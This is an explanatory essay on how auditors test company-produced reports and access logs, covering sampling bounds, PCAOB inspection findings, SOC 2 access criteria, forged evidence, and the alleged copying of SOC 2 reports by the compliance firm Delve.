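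One-off reports, which Armanino calls ad hoc queries, carry the highest risk. Someone writes a query to answer a single question and chooses the parameters freely. Nobody else has tested the query, and IT general controls do not cover it. Armanino adds that an auditor without help from IT specialists cannot tell whether the parameters will produce a complete and accurate report.

These ratings are a sensible starting point, but they describe the program, not how people use it. A standard report run for the wrong company or month is still wrong. BDO also found that different users, or the same user in different periods, often choose different parameters for the same report. It advises auditors to establish who can run a report and, separately, who can change its logic or the underlying data. A custom report that twenty people can edit may deserve more suspicion than a one-off query an auditor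 watched an engineer write.

With benchmarking, an auditor can rely on an earlier test of a standard report's logic in later years. A one-off query may never run again, so the auditor has to test each one separately. An engineer at an AI developer who extracts rows from an access log for an outside reviewer will often use a one-off query.

### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors usually vouch and trace only a sample of items, so they need to know what a sample without errors proves about the rest. Suppose that a fraction p of the rows in a long list is wrong, and the auditor draws n rows at random. Each row has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 1 − C, where C is the confidence that the auditor wants. Solving (1 − p)^n = 1 − C gives

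p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

With 25 items and 90 percent confidence, 1 − C is 0.1. The 25th root of 0.1 is 0.912, so the upper bound is 0.088, or about 9 percent. With 100 items and 95 percent confidence, the 100th root of 0.05 is 0.970, and the bound is about 3 percent.

| Items checked, no errors found | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
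| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The confidence level describes how often a sample would mislead the auditor. If 9 percent of the rows were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still contain no errors a little less than one time in ten. So even if all 25 sampled rows are correct, a list of 10,000 could contain nearly 900 wrong ones. If one of the 25 is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate at 90 percent confidence rises to about 15 percent.

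To halve the bound, the auditor has to check roughly twice as many rows. At 95 percent confidence, it takes 299 correct rows to bring the bound below 1 percent and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1 percent. The formula assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. For a short list the true bound is lower, and it reaches zero when the auditor has checked every row.

A bound of 9 percent can still be useful to a financial auditor, who seldom relies on one sample alone. If the list also agrees with the ledger and the auditor has separately checked its largest items, the remaining errors are likely to be small. The formula accounts for the number of errors but not their size.

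The same arithmetic applies to completeness if the auditor samples from an independent source. If 25 randomly chosen shipping documents all lead to a recorded sale, the auditor can say with 90 percent confidence that less than 9 percent of the documented shipments are missing from the sales records. The test does not cover shipments that have no document.

Software now lets auditors check every row of many lists, which removes the uncertainty of sampling, but they still have to test whether each list is complete. In 2024, the Board amended AS 1105 and a companion standard to clarify auditors' duties when they use technology to analyse data, according to a notice on the SEC website. It also added a rule on electronic information that a company received from others.

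### What PCAOB inspectors found

PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits after the firms have issued their opinions. If they discuss a problem with the firm and still think the work may have fallen short, they send the firm a comment form. The PCAOB staff reported that about 17 percent of the comment forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described failures to test the accuracy and completeness of data or reports, or the controls over them. One audit can lead to several forms or none, so this is not the share of audits with such failures. The figure also covers reports from outside companies that process a client's data. It is still a large share for one subject, twelve years after the Board adopted the rule.

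One typical failure was to draw a sample from a list without testing whether the list was complete, in some cases for an account where the auditor had identified a significant risk. Inspectors also found auditors who had not tested the data that specialists used, such as the data behind estimates of oil and gas reserves. To estimate what a company owes in pensions, an actuary needs a list of employees with details such as their ages and salaries, and some auditors had not tested these lists either. If the list leaves out 200 employees, the estimate will be too low even if the actuary makes no mistake.

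Auditors also used untested reports to predict what a company's figures should be. In one common method, the auditor predicts revenue from other data and investigates if the recorded figure is far from the prediction. Inspectors repeatedly found that auditors had not assessed whether the reports behind these predictions were reliable. If the company's sales department produced both the data used for the prediction and the recorded figure, the prediction may match the recorded figure because both contain the same error.

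The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes similar faults. Some auditors did not test the accuracy and completeness of the year-end inventory list before using it to check that the goods existed. Some used software to match revenue with related entries and noticed that some of the data was unrelated to revenue, but did not consider what this meant for their work.

Other auditors had not sufficiently tested whether they had all the journal entries from which they chose items to examine for fraud. An auditor can test whether a set of entries is complete by adding them to each account's opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance. If an account opened at $3 million, the entries add $1.2 million and the ledger closes at $4.5 million, $300,000 of entries are missing. This test does not detect missing entries that cancel each other out. If someone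 records a false sale in March, reverses it in April and leaves both entries out of the file, every balance will still agree. Auditors therefore also look for gaps in the entry numbers.

Later inspection figures are better, but they cover audit failings of all kinds. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence. Across all inspected firms, the staff put this share at 46 percent in 2023 and estimated it at 39 percent in 2024. Ho and Flook (2026) followed the six largest firms into 2025 in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit about 80 percent of the market value of American public companies.

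| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Testing data and reports remained a weak point outside the Big Four. According to Ho and Flook, it was one of the two most common kinds of serious deficiency at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, along with testing estimates. BDO publishes clear guidance on testing IPE, so knowing the procedure may be less of a problem than following it on every audit. But the PCAOB reviewed only 29 of BDO's audits and 27 of Grant Thornton's, so one more or one fewer deficient audit would change either firm's deficiency rate by more than three percentage points.

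These rates are not estimates of the share of all audits that are deficient, because the PCAOB selects most of the audits it reviews based on risk. The staff expected to report serious deficiencies in about 37 percent of the audits they chose based on risk in 2024, but only about 19 percent of those they chose at random.

The fall in 2025 may also reflect a change in the regulator. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) raises the possibility that a deregulatory SEC had brought the PCAOB under tighter control, but calls any answer speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. The rate had already fallen in 2024, and EY credited its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, so better auditing probably explains at least part of the trend. Later figures may be hard to compare with these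 because the PCAOB (2026) is considering an inspection approach that draws more on firms' systems of quality control.

### Whether the tests become box-ticking

An audit team may keep an inventory of every report it uses, listing each report's source system, how it was tested and the conclusion. The PCAOB staff recommend this as good practice. But an inventory also makes it easy for testing to become routine. An auditor can attach a screenshot, note that the row counts match, and mark the report as tested without asking whether the query should have included another warehouse.

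Companies have to produce much of the evidence, and they find it a burden. Armanino wrote that financial controllers often greet the subject with "Oh no, more work", and admitted that they were right. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence*, a blog post for compliance staff, asks whether any of it matters if audit firms keep ignoring the regulator's warnings. It advises companies to deal with the problem before their auditors do.

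The profession has a broader objection to the inspection findings. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) stresses that inspections measure compliance with standards and do not comprehensively assess a firm. On this view, an auditor who failed to test a report may have broken a rule without letting an error into the accounts, since the report may have been accurate.

The PCAOB staff accept part of this. In their 2025 update, they wrote that a serious finding does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, but it does mean that nobody could rely on the auditor's opinion as reasonable assurance when the firm issued it. Firms often do more work after such a finding, which sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes uncovers an error that leads the company to correct its accounts. The staff's argument is stronger. Investors pay for an auditor's opinion because they can't check the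 accounts themselves, and an opinion that is right only by luck does not give them the assurance they paid for.

The staff address box-ticking less directly, warning in the same update that auditors should never treat fraud procedures as "routine requirements that need to be checked to complete a list". Those procedures include testing whether the set of journal entries is complete, but the staff were not discussing reports in general. Their earlier point about signatures is more useful because the same reasoning applies to any test of a report. A signature is weak evidence because a manager can sign a bad list as easily as a good one. Similarly, if an accountant exports a file, edits it and then takes a screenshot of the row count, the screenshot will match the file whatever the accountant removed. If the auditor instead reads the count from the live system, a mismatch with the file can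 reveal missing rows.

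## Access logs as evidence in SOC 2 examinations, 2011 to 2026

Financial auditors seldom need to know who opened a file, because reading a file does not change the accounts. Customers who store their data with another company care a great deal about who reads that data. The accountants who examine such a company's security often have to rely on access logs that the company produced itself.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

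In 2011 the AICPA introduced three kinds of report on service providers, according to an article that year in its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. A SOC 1 report concerns controls that affect customers' financial statements. A SOC 2 report concerns security and related subjects, and its Type 2 version describes the auditor's tests. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion without describing the tests. In a 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, an AICPA vice president explained why a SOC 2 report is not a certification.

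ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) shows what a Type 2 report contains. ATPI arranges business travel for other companies, and the report covers its booking system from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025. It opens with management's assertion that the controls worked, followed by the auditor's opinion and the company's description of its system. The tests of controls take up about 118 of the report's roughly 140 pages. The report ends with management's responses to the exceptions, which are the tests where a control failed. The auditor did not examine those responses.

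The auditor concluded that ATPI had described its system properly and that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the three months. A Type 1 report includes no opinion on whether the controls worked and no detailed account of tests, so it provides little evidence about a log covering a period of time.

The Type 2 opinion states that the controls gave reasonable assurance that ATPI met its service commitments and system requirements. It does not state that no intruder entered the booking system. Commitments are promises management makes to customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements, so the company largely decides what it has to achieve. The auditor also warned that people can make mistakes or get round any system of controls.

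### The criteria on access, monitoring and information

The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, there are 61 criteria. Every report covers security, and management chooses whether to add any of the other four categories in the title. ATPI added availability.

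The code "CC" marks the common criteria, which apply to all five categories. The CC6 group deals with access. CC6.1 requires the company to restrict access to its information and identify its users. CC6.2 requires it to authorise users before giving them credentials and to remove the credentials when the authorisation ends. CC6.3 requires it to match people's access to their roles, taking into account least privilege (nobody has more access than the job needs) and segregation of duties.

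The CC7 criteria cover monitoring. A company must look for changes to its settings that create new weaknesses (CC7.1) and watch its systems for anomalies that suggest an attack, an accident or an error (CC7.2). The AICPA's list of anomalies includes authorised staff taking unauthorised actions, which access logs are well suited to detecting.

CC2.1 concerns the information that controls depend on. The AICPA describes good information as "timely, current, accurate, complete, accessible, protected, verifiable, and retained". An access log can lack any of these qualities. If an administrator can edit it, it is not protected, and if the system deletes its rows after a month, the company has not retained it.

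The AICPA illustrates the SOC 2 criteria with about 300 notes called points of focus, and a company does not have to satisfy every one. The criteria never mention access logs. The point of focus that mentions logging, under CC7.2, says only that a company's procedures may include "logging of unusual system activities". A company could therefore record failed logins and permission changes but not ordinary reads, and still meet the criterion.

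In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but did not change the criteria. One addition, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), concerns the completeness and accuracy of information used in the system. Baker Tilly relates it to the information that staff use when they perform controls. For example, if a security analyst reviews a log every Monday, the company should have some reason to believe that the log is complete.

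### The service auditor's duty to test the company's information

The auditor's duties come from the AICPA's attestation standards, the rules for examining subjects other than financial statements. ATPI's auditor worked under two of these standards, AT-C 105 and AT-C 205. O'Reilly's chapter *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* lists evaluating the reliability of the entity's information among the auditor's tasks, along with sampling and obtaining written representations (signed statements from management).

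According to *IPE Fundamentals for SOC Examinations* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, auditors must evaluate all the information they use in testing, whatever its source or format. A computer-generated list does not become evidence merely because management uses it every day. The firm says auditors look at the systems that produced the information, the report's logic and parameters, and any manual steps.

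The firm lists three possible responses when the auditor cannot rely on the information: testing more items, asking for other evidence, or concluding that the control did not work. The last has no close equivalent when a financial auditor checks a balance, because that auditor can turn to another source and may still find that the total is right. A service auditor examines the controls themselves, so a lack of reliable evidence that a control operated can become a finding in the report.

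The AICPA's SOC 2 guide also covers how to describe these tests in a Type 2 report, according to a contents list from the bookseller World of Books. A customer can therefore check the report for how the auditor tested the lists the samples came from, and should ask if that description is missing.

Auditors ask for evidence of how the company produced each list. *SOC 2 Challenges*, an article by Moschella, a manager at the accounting firm Keiter, names three forms of evidence: a screenshot of the dates and options selected, a copy of the query, or watching an employee run it. Auditors prefer a list from a computer system to one that staff keep by hand. If nothing else exists, they may accept a handwritten list, such as a list of people who hold office keys, provided that the company can show that only appropriate staff can change it. That restriction protects the list from tampering but doesn't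 prevent omissions, such as a receptionist forgetting to record a key.

### Three uses of a log

How complete a log has to be depends on what the auditor wants to conclude from it. The auditor may use it as the population for testing another control. For example, to test whether managers approve software changes before customers receive them, the auditor samples releases from the year's log and checks for approvals.

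Suppose a computer fault erased ten of 2,000 releases from the log. If the fault struck at random, a sample from the remaining 1,990 is just as informative about approvals. Even if none of the ten had an approval, the true failure rate would be only about half a percentage point higher than the rate in the log. The log is much less useful if programmers can release software by a route it does not record, because unapproved releases would tend to go that way. Moschella advises companies to generate the list of releases as close as possible to the release process.

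A control may also consist of reviewing a log. For example, an analyst reads the log every week, or software searches it and raises alerts. The auditor then tests whether staff carried out the reviews and dealt with the alerts. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns readers of SOC 2 reports about auditors who inspect a single alert. One alert proves that the software is running, but not that staff resolved alerts consistently over the period.

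A review works only if the log covers all the relevant systems. If forty servers send records to the analyst and five newer ones do not, the analyst can carry out every review and never see an intruder on those five. Losing scattered rows matters less, because intruders usually leave more than one. If a log loses a fraction q of its rows at random, an intrusion that leaves m rows disappears entirely with probability q^m. With a 1 percent loss and three rows, that probability is one in a million.

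An access log has to be most complete when it is used as evidence that something did not happen. A company may claim that no former employee logged in during the year and offer a log with no such login. Here m is 1, because a single login makes the claim false, and the same 1 percent loss means a 1 percent chance that the log is missing that login. The formula also assumes that rows disappear by accident, so it understates the risk if a former employee can get someone in the IT department to delete the row.

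A SOC 2 opinion does not directly include claims that something did not happen, but other parts of the report can. ATPI's description of its system, for example, covers incidents in the previous three months. A company that reports no incidents there is claiming that none occurred, and its logs will probably be the main evidence.

### From the event to the auditor's file

Log entries, like ledger entries, can be wrong because of errors in the source data, the extraction, the query or later editing. Settings also determine whether a log entry is created at all.

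The system needs to have been recording reads in June. Many systems record some types of event only if an administrator turns on logging for them. Moschella gives the example of a firewall, which controls traffic between networks and generally records changes to its own rules only if someone has enabled optional logging. The relevant IT general controls cover access to the logging settings and approval of changes to them. To test these controls, the auditor gets a list of everyone who can turn logging off and compares it with their jobs. The auditor also traces each change in the system's record of settings changes to an approval.

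A screenshot of the settings taken in January shows only that logging was on in January. KPMG makes this point about rules that stop programmers from changing software without a review. People can turn these rules off and on again, so an auditor should check whether the company monitored them throughout the period, as well as whether they are on. The same applies to logging. The AICPA's points of focus under CC7.1 include software that alerts staff to unauthorised changes in configuration files, and the auditor can test whether such alerts cover the logging settings.

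A small program on each server then usually sends the row to a central store, and that program can crash, lose its connection or be missing from a new machine. KPMG describes a similar gap in compliance software, which can confirm that encryption is on for the databases it monitors but cannot by itself establish that it monitors all the relevant ones. To find missing servers, the auditor compares the company's inventory of servers with the list of servers whose rows arrived. The inventory is IPE too, so the auditor might check it against the cloud provider's bill.

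Servers can also stop sending logs for a while. Companies can detect this with an alert that fires when a source stops sending, which works best if every server sends a routine signal every few minutes. Without that signal, nobody can tell a failed connection from a period with no activity. To test the alert, the auditor finds a day on which a source stopped and looks for the alert and the repair, or asks the company to disconnect a test server and waits for the alert. The auditor can also open a test file, note the time and look for the matching row in the log. This traces an event that the auditor created, so there is no doubt that it happened, but it is evidence only about that system on that day.

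The servers' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the company closed a former employee's account at 17:00, and the file server recorded a read from that account at 17:02. If the file server's clock was five minutes fast, the read took place at 16:57 and broke no rule. To prevent this, companies set every server's clock from a common source. The auditor compares the clocks of several servers and checks how the company detects drift.

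The auditor obtains a list of everyone who can edit or delete stored log entries and checks whether any of them also administer the servers that the log covers. Some storage systems block all changes for a fixed period, even by administrators. The auditor can test this by watching an administrator try to delete a test entry.

The row also has to be kept until the auditor arrives in January. If the store deletes rows after 90 days and the auditor arrives on 15 January, the oldest row is from 17 October, and the record of the engineer's read in June has been deleted. The auditor checks the retention setting, its history of changes, and whether rows exist from the first day of the period. Counting the rows for each day is also useful, since a day with none, or with far fewer than usual, needs an explanation.

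Finally, someone runs a query and exports the result. The auditor tests the query directly, as with financial records, but log searches have their own problems. A search tool may display only the first 10,000 matches, and a search for the engineer's name will miss reads the engineer made through a shared or automated account. According to EY, the 2022 points of focus refer specifically to system and service accounts, which belong to programs, and to contractor and supplier accounts.

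To use a log as evidence that something did not happen, an auditor needs both the tests of controls, which cover the whole period, and direct tests such as the test file and the attempted deletion. If the company has no record of changes to its logging settings, neither kind of test can fill that gap for June.

### Checking departed staff against the payroll

Auditors use many of these steps in a common test of whether a company removes people's access when they leave. In an invented example, a software company tells its customers that it closes a leaver's accounts within one working day. The examination covers a calendar year, and the criterion is CC6.2.

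The auditor first needs a list of people who left the company, and Moschella compares two sources for it. The ticketing system holds managers' requests to the IT team to close accounts, and the payroll system shows everyone the company stopped paying. Payroll is the better source because the ticketing system omits anyone whose manager forgot to send a request. An auditor who relied on tickets would test only the cases in which the first step of the process had worked.

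The payroll list shows 60 leavers. To test whether it is complete, the auditor checks that the query ran to 31 December and then compares headcounts. The company had 400 employees on 1 January and hired 85 during the year, so if 60 left, there should be 425 at the end. The December payroll has 425 names. The payroll does not cover contractors, whom the company pays through invoices, so the auditor asks for a separate list of them.

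The auditor then compares all 60 names with the dates on which the IT team closed their accounts. According to Moschella, most systems can report when an account was created and disabled, but many cannot list changes to a person's access in between. Microsoft Active Directory, a very common system for managing accounts, is one of them. Some companies buy an extra tool to record these changes, while others save a list of permissions every week and compare the lists. Weekly lists miss anyone who gained and lost access between two saves.

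The company closed 57 of the 60 accounts on time. The other three were late.

| Leaver | Last day at work | Account closed | Days open | Days without file-store logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | 4 March | 9 March | 5 | 0 |
| Brandt | 28 May | 16 June | 19 | 7 |
| Castel | 2 October | Still open on 31 December | 90 | 0 |

Nobody had sent a message about Brandt or Castel, so an auditor who started from the ticketing system would have seen 58 leavers and one late closure, a failure rate of 1.7 percent instead of the true 5 percent.

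The company replies that no harm came of it, because none of the three used their accounts after leaving. The auditor searches the access log for the three accounts and finds no rows after their last days at work. For Adeyemi and Castel this is fair evidence, provided that the controls over logging passed their tests. For Brandt, the log provides no evidence about the seven days from 3 to 9 June, because an engineer had switched off logging on the file store while moving it to new hardware. The change was approved, and nobody did anything wrong.

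The auditor may be able to fill the gap from another record. If staff can reach the file store only through a remote-access gateway, and the gateway's log is complete and shows no connection by Brandt in early June, the claim is more credible. Even then, the search covers only the leavers' own accounts. If Castel knew the password of a shared administrator account, a later login with that password would not appear under Castel's name.

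The auditor still reports three exceptions, because the control failed each time whether or not anyone used the accounts. The company can explain in its response that nobody used them, but the auditor gives no opinion on that response.

### Why a log is harder to test than a ledger

The payroll list passed a check that its numbers added up, but the access log could not have been checked this way. A ledger's numbers must also add up, and double-entry bookkeeping adds a further check by recording every transaction twice, so the books don't balance if one half is missing.

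An access log has no balancing total to check it against, because reading a file doesn't change the file. If a log shows 4,112 reads in June, no other figure in the system has to match that number.

An auditor can also check a ledger by writing to the other parties to its transactions, such as customers and banks. A file read usually has no other party. The auditor can ask an employee whether they opened a file at 10:15, which is a form of vouching, but doesn't know whom to ask about a read that isn't in the log.

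Designers of logging systems have partial substitutes. They can number the rows, so that a deletion leaves a gap. They can also attach to each row a short code calculated from that row and the one before, so that altering or removing a row leaves a code that no longer matches. Neither method reveals rows missing from the end unless someone has kept the latest number or code elsewhere. More importantly, both protect only the rows that the system wrote. A read made while logging was off never received a number, so the sequence continues without a gap when logging resumes.

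The other difficulty is that the people with the most access to the files often run the log as well. An administrator may be able to switch off logging, copy a file and switch logging on again. If the system records that logging was switched off, that entry becomes the most important one in the log, and it has to reach a store that the administrator cannot change. Moschella applies the same principle to software releases, advising that people who can release software should not be able to alter the release logs.

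A small company may have only three engineers, all of whom administer everything. Under the AICPA's points of focus, management should choose another control where dividing duties is not practical. For example, the system could automatically message the finance director whenever anyone changes the logging settings. The director may not understand the message but can ask about it, and an engineer who wants to act in secret would also have to block the message. An auditor would test this control by checking who can change where the message is sent.

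A company can also let its cloud provider keep the log in a form that the company's own staff cannot edit. This is the most independent source many companies have. But the evidence then depends on the provider's controls, which the company's SOC 2 report may not cover.

### Chosen scope, carved-out providers and small samples

Management decides much about an examination before it begins. KPMG's *SOC 2* (2025) lists the first decisions, which include identifying the services, the system and the risks. For example, METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers one named platform, the security category and a single date, 1 August 2025. A narrow scope is legitimate, and METR states it on the cover, but a customer who hears only that an organisation "has SOC 2" would not know the scope.

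The scope may also leave out the company that stores the data. ATPI runs its booking system on Microsoft Azure and uses software from TripStax. Its auditor did not examine either supplier's services and had "not evaluated" the suppliers' controls that ATPI's own controls depend on. Auditors call this exclusion a carve-out. A Type 2 report for OneTrust, which sells compliance software, has an almost identical sentence, so the wording appears to be standard.

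A carve-out matters for logs because the cloud provider often writes them. AWS, for example, warns that its server access logs may be missing rows. If the provider's logging service loses rows, the company's auditor can test the company's settings and permissions without ever examining the part that failed. The reader has to obtain the provider's own SOC 2 report and check that it covers the logging service and the same months. The conclusions in that report will probably depend on customers having switched logging on and restricted who can turn it off, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. If nobody reads both reports, a control that neither auditor tested can go unnoticed even though both reports are clean.

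Many reports also cover a short period. ATPI's covers 90 days, and a customer with a question about October 2024 would find no tests from that month. Deloitte (2025) advises readers to ask whether the period suits them and what to do about any gap in coverage.

Sampling is a further limit, because even if a sample of 25 items contains no errors, the error rate could be as high as about 9 percent at 90 percent confidence. Many security controls operate too rarely to supply even 25 items. Moschella's example is a weekly control, where the population is the weeks of the year. Suppose an analyst should review the access log every week and missed five of the 52 reviews. If the auditor picks five weeks at random, the chance that all five show a review is C(47, 5) / C(52, 5), or 59 percent. The auditor would have to check 19 weeks to bring that chance below 10 percent. An intruder may have been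 active in one of the missed weeks, and an intruder with access to the analyst's calendar could arrange for that.

A SOC 2 report may not give the sample and population sizes needed for this arithmetic. Older rules, which the PCAOB publishes, covered reports on service companies written for financial auditors. They required the auditor to state whether a sample or every item had been tested, but not how large the population was. Customers reading a SOC 2 report can ask for both sizes.

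Sample sizes should also vary with each company's risks. The AICPA's peer review programme, in which accountants inspect other firms' work, now looks for SOC 2 reports that are too alike. A firm's engagements do not meet professional standards if they have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because nobody designed them for the client, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). One report is often not enough to spot this, so reviewers who suspect a problem may compare about five from different partners.

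## Altered files and ready-made SOC 2 reports, 2020 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far are designed to find mistakes, such as a query that leaves out a sales office or a server that stops sending its rows. They also catch some frauds, but only if the records the auditor compares are genuine. If somebody wrote the approvals the night before the test, an auditor could match every read in a log to an approval without learning whether anyone had approved the reads when they happened.

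Forgery takes less work now than it did at the time of the Equity Funding fraud. Anyone can change the date on a PDF invoice within a minute, and the result may look exactly like the original.

In 2020 the AICPA issued SAS No. 142, *Audit Evidence*, for audits outside the PCAOB's authority, mostly audits of private companies. Under the standard, the reliability of information depends on its accuracy, completeness, authenticity and freedom from management bias. A document is authentic if it is what it is presented as. Suppose a manager agrees by phone in June that an engineer may read a file, then in December writes an approval dated June to supply the missing record. The approval is accurate, since the manager did agree, but it is not an authentic record from June.

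Bias is a risk wherever management can choose what the information includes. Managers who want a shorter access log may decide that backup copies of a file don't count as the file, and so leave out access to them. Every row in the shorter log can still be true and genuine. An authentic log can also be incomplete, such as an unedited log from a server that stopped recording for a week.

### Documents that look false

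The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. But AS 1105 requires them to change their planned tests or add new ones if something suggests that a document may not be authentic, or that somebody has changed its terms without telling them. They must also consider how this affects the rest of the audit.

For example, suppose an auditor samples 25 approvals from a ticketing system that numbers tickets in the order they are created. Three of them, dated March, May and August, have consecutive numbers, so someone probably created all three at about the same time. The auditor could ask for the creation times from the system's database, look for other clusters among the year's tickets, and separately question the managers named on them.

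If the database shows that one employee created the three tickets on a December afternoon, the three approvals are missing and the employee gave the auditor false evidence. The auditor then has to reconsider everything else that came from that employee, perhaps including the access log. A bigger sample of tickets would not solve the problem, because the employee could have invented those too, and under AS 1105 more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

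There is a good case for this limit on auditors' duties, since most documents are genuine and a forensic examination of each one would cost far more than it is worth. But a competent forgery gives no sign of being false, so it never triggers the duty to investigate. Auditors protect themselves better by choosing evidence that is hard to forge. AS 1105 ranks original documents above copies and scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over how the company made and kept them.

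### Bank records that arrive through the company

Auditors now receive much of their evidence from outside a company as files the company has stored. For example, a bank's record of customer payments may pass through the company's accounting software before the auditor sees it. The PCAOB's earlier standards did not specify what an auditor should do about such files, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). Auditors had also begun to use software to test every transaction in an account, and the PCAOB's investor advisers worried that auditors might rely too much on data from the company.

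In June 2024 the Board added paragraph .10A to AS 1105. It applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that use the calendar year, the first accounts it covers are those for 2026. The auditor has to take two steps:

1. Understand where the company got the information, how the company received, stored and processed it, and what changes it made before handing the information over.
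2. Test whether the company modified the information and judge the effect of any changes, or else test the controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

In September 2025 the Board issued a policy statement on how to apply the paragraph, and its staff published worked examples in the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). The first example covers invoices from a large number of suppliers, none of them related to the company. The company stores the PDF files as they arrive, each invoice is a tiny part of the total, and the risk of error is low. The auditor concludes that there is no more than a "remote" possibility, which in American accounting means slight, that somebody altered the invoices in a way that would make them unreliable. The staff will then not treat skipping the separate testing in step 2 as a breach of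 the standard. The auditor still has to carry out step 1, because the conclusion depends on knowing how the company handles the invoices.

In the second example, an auditor checks whether a company's recorded sales took place by comparing all the settled ones with records of customers' payments. The bank sends these records every day, and the auditor has to test them because the company's software converts them into a format it can store. The staff accept either of two methods. The auditor can compare some of the payments with the bank statements, which the auditor has already found reliable while auditing cash, or test the company's controls over the daily feed, including its IT general controls.

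The first test is vouching, so it exposes payments that the company invented or inflated, the kind that could support a false sale. It does not expose payments that the company deleted from the file. The company gets the bank statements through its online banking portal, so the test is only as reliable as the auditor's earlier work on those statements.

The third example shows that one test can sometimes serve two purposes. A tax manager downloads each jurisdiction's tax rates and types them into the company's system. The auditor, who needs the rates to recalculate the tax bill, compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites. That comparison also establishes that the file is reliable.

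### Why an internal access log is different

An access log that a company's own servers write falls under the older paragraph, .10, like any other information the company produces. Paragraph .10A covers information the company received from outside. Its test for modification depends on an original existing outside the company, and an internal log has none.

A log that a cloud provider writes and the company downloads is harder to classify. It resembles the bank feed, because an outsider made the record and the company could have altered it before the auditor received it. It would be sensible to ask both the .10 and .10A questions, whichever paragraph strictly applies.

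The first step of .10A is useful for any log. The auditor lists each place the rows pass through, from the server to the file on the auditor's laptop, and finds out who could change them at each one. The auditor may find that four engineers can edit the central store, but that a copy of each row goes within seconds to an account that only the finance department controls. The auditor can then use the copy like the bank statement in the staff's example, at least to check for tampering by the engineers.

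The reasoning about remote risk is much less useful for these logs. The staff reached its conclusion about the invoices because the risk was low and each invoice was unimportant. In an access log, a single row can refute a claim that nobody outside a small group read a file, so the test for modification matters most here.

### The leaked Delve reports

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused a company called Delve of supplying both the evidence for SOC 2 examinations and the auditors' conclusions. The alleged conduct is broader than editing a row or backdating an approval, which damages one piece of evidence.

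Delve is a compliance platform, which means it sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after leaving the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that it promised to make companies compliant within days instead of weeks or months. Compliance platforms usually collect evidence and track tasks, and an independent accounting firm then tests the controls and writes the opinion.

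The accusations came from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long post by someone at a former Delve customer, with help from people at other customers. In December 2025, a few hundred customers had received an anonymous email about a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open online. The spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports. DeepDelver's group searched the text of 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for a different security standard.

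Of the 494 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices, and 492 contained a sentence with the same grammatical mistake. The wording also changed in batches. In early August 2025, someone inserted a missing "The" in one sentence, and the reports from then on included it. Even the report for the one company that had written its own detailed system description had the same controls and conclusions as the rest.

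Shared wording is weak evidence on its own, because companies with similar systems may well have similar controls. The test results are harder to explain. An auditor cannot test some controls unless something triggers them. If a company promises to delete departing customers' data but no customer departs, the auditor notes that the control could not be tested. DeepDelver found 259 Type 2 reports in the leak, and all of them recorded that no customer had left during the period, that no significant change had occurred among key staff, and that there had been no security incidents. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

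If each company independently had a 99 percent chance of going three months without losing a customer, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.99^259, or about 7 percent. At 90 percent, which is still generous for a young software company, the chance is about one in 700 billion. DeepDelver accepted that 250 companies might all have avoided a security breach, but the same result for customers and staff makes copying by far the most likely explanation.

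Some drafts also contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results while the spaces for the customer's signature, business description and network diagram were still blank. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarised related allegations that the conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports rated controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response.

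DeepDelver also alleged that the platform supplied the evidence. By this account, customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten standard risks, and three invented security incidents for a required drill. DeepDelver also wrote that Delve marked security training and device checks as passed when some of the author's colleagues had not completed them. These claims rest on the author's own experience and screenshots, so they are harder for an outsider to check than the text of the reports.

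### Delve's answer

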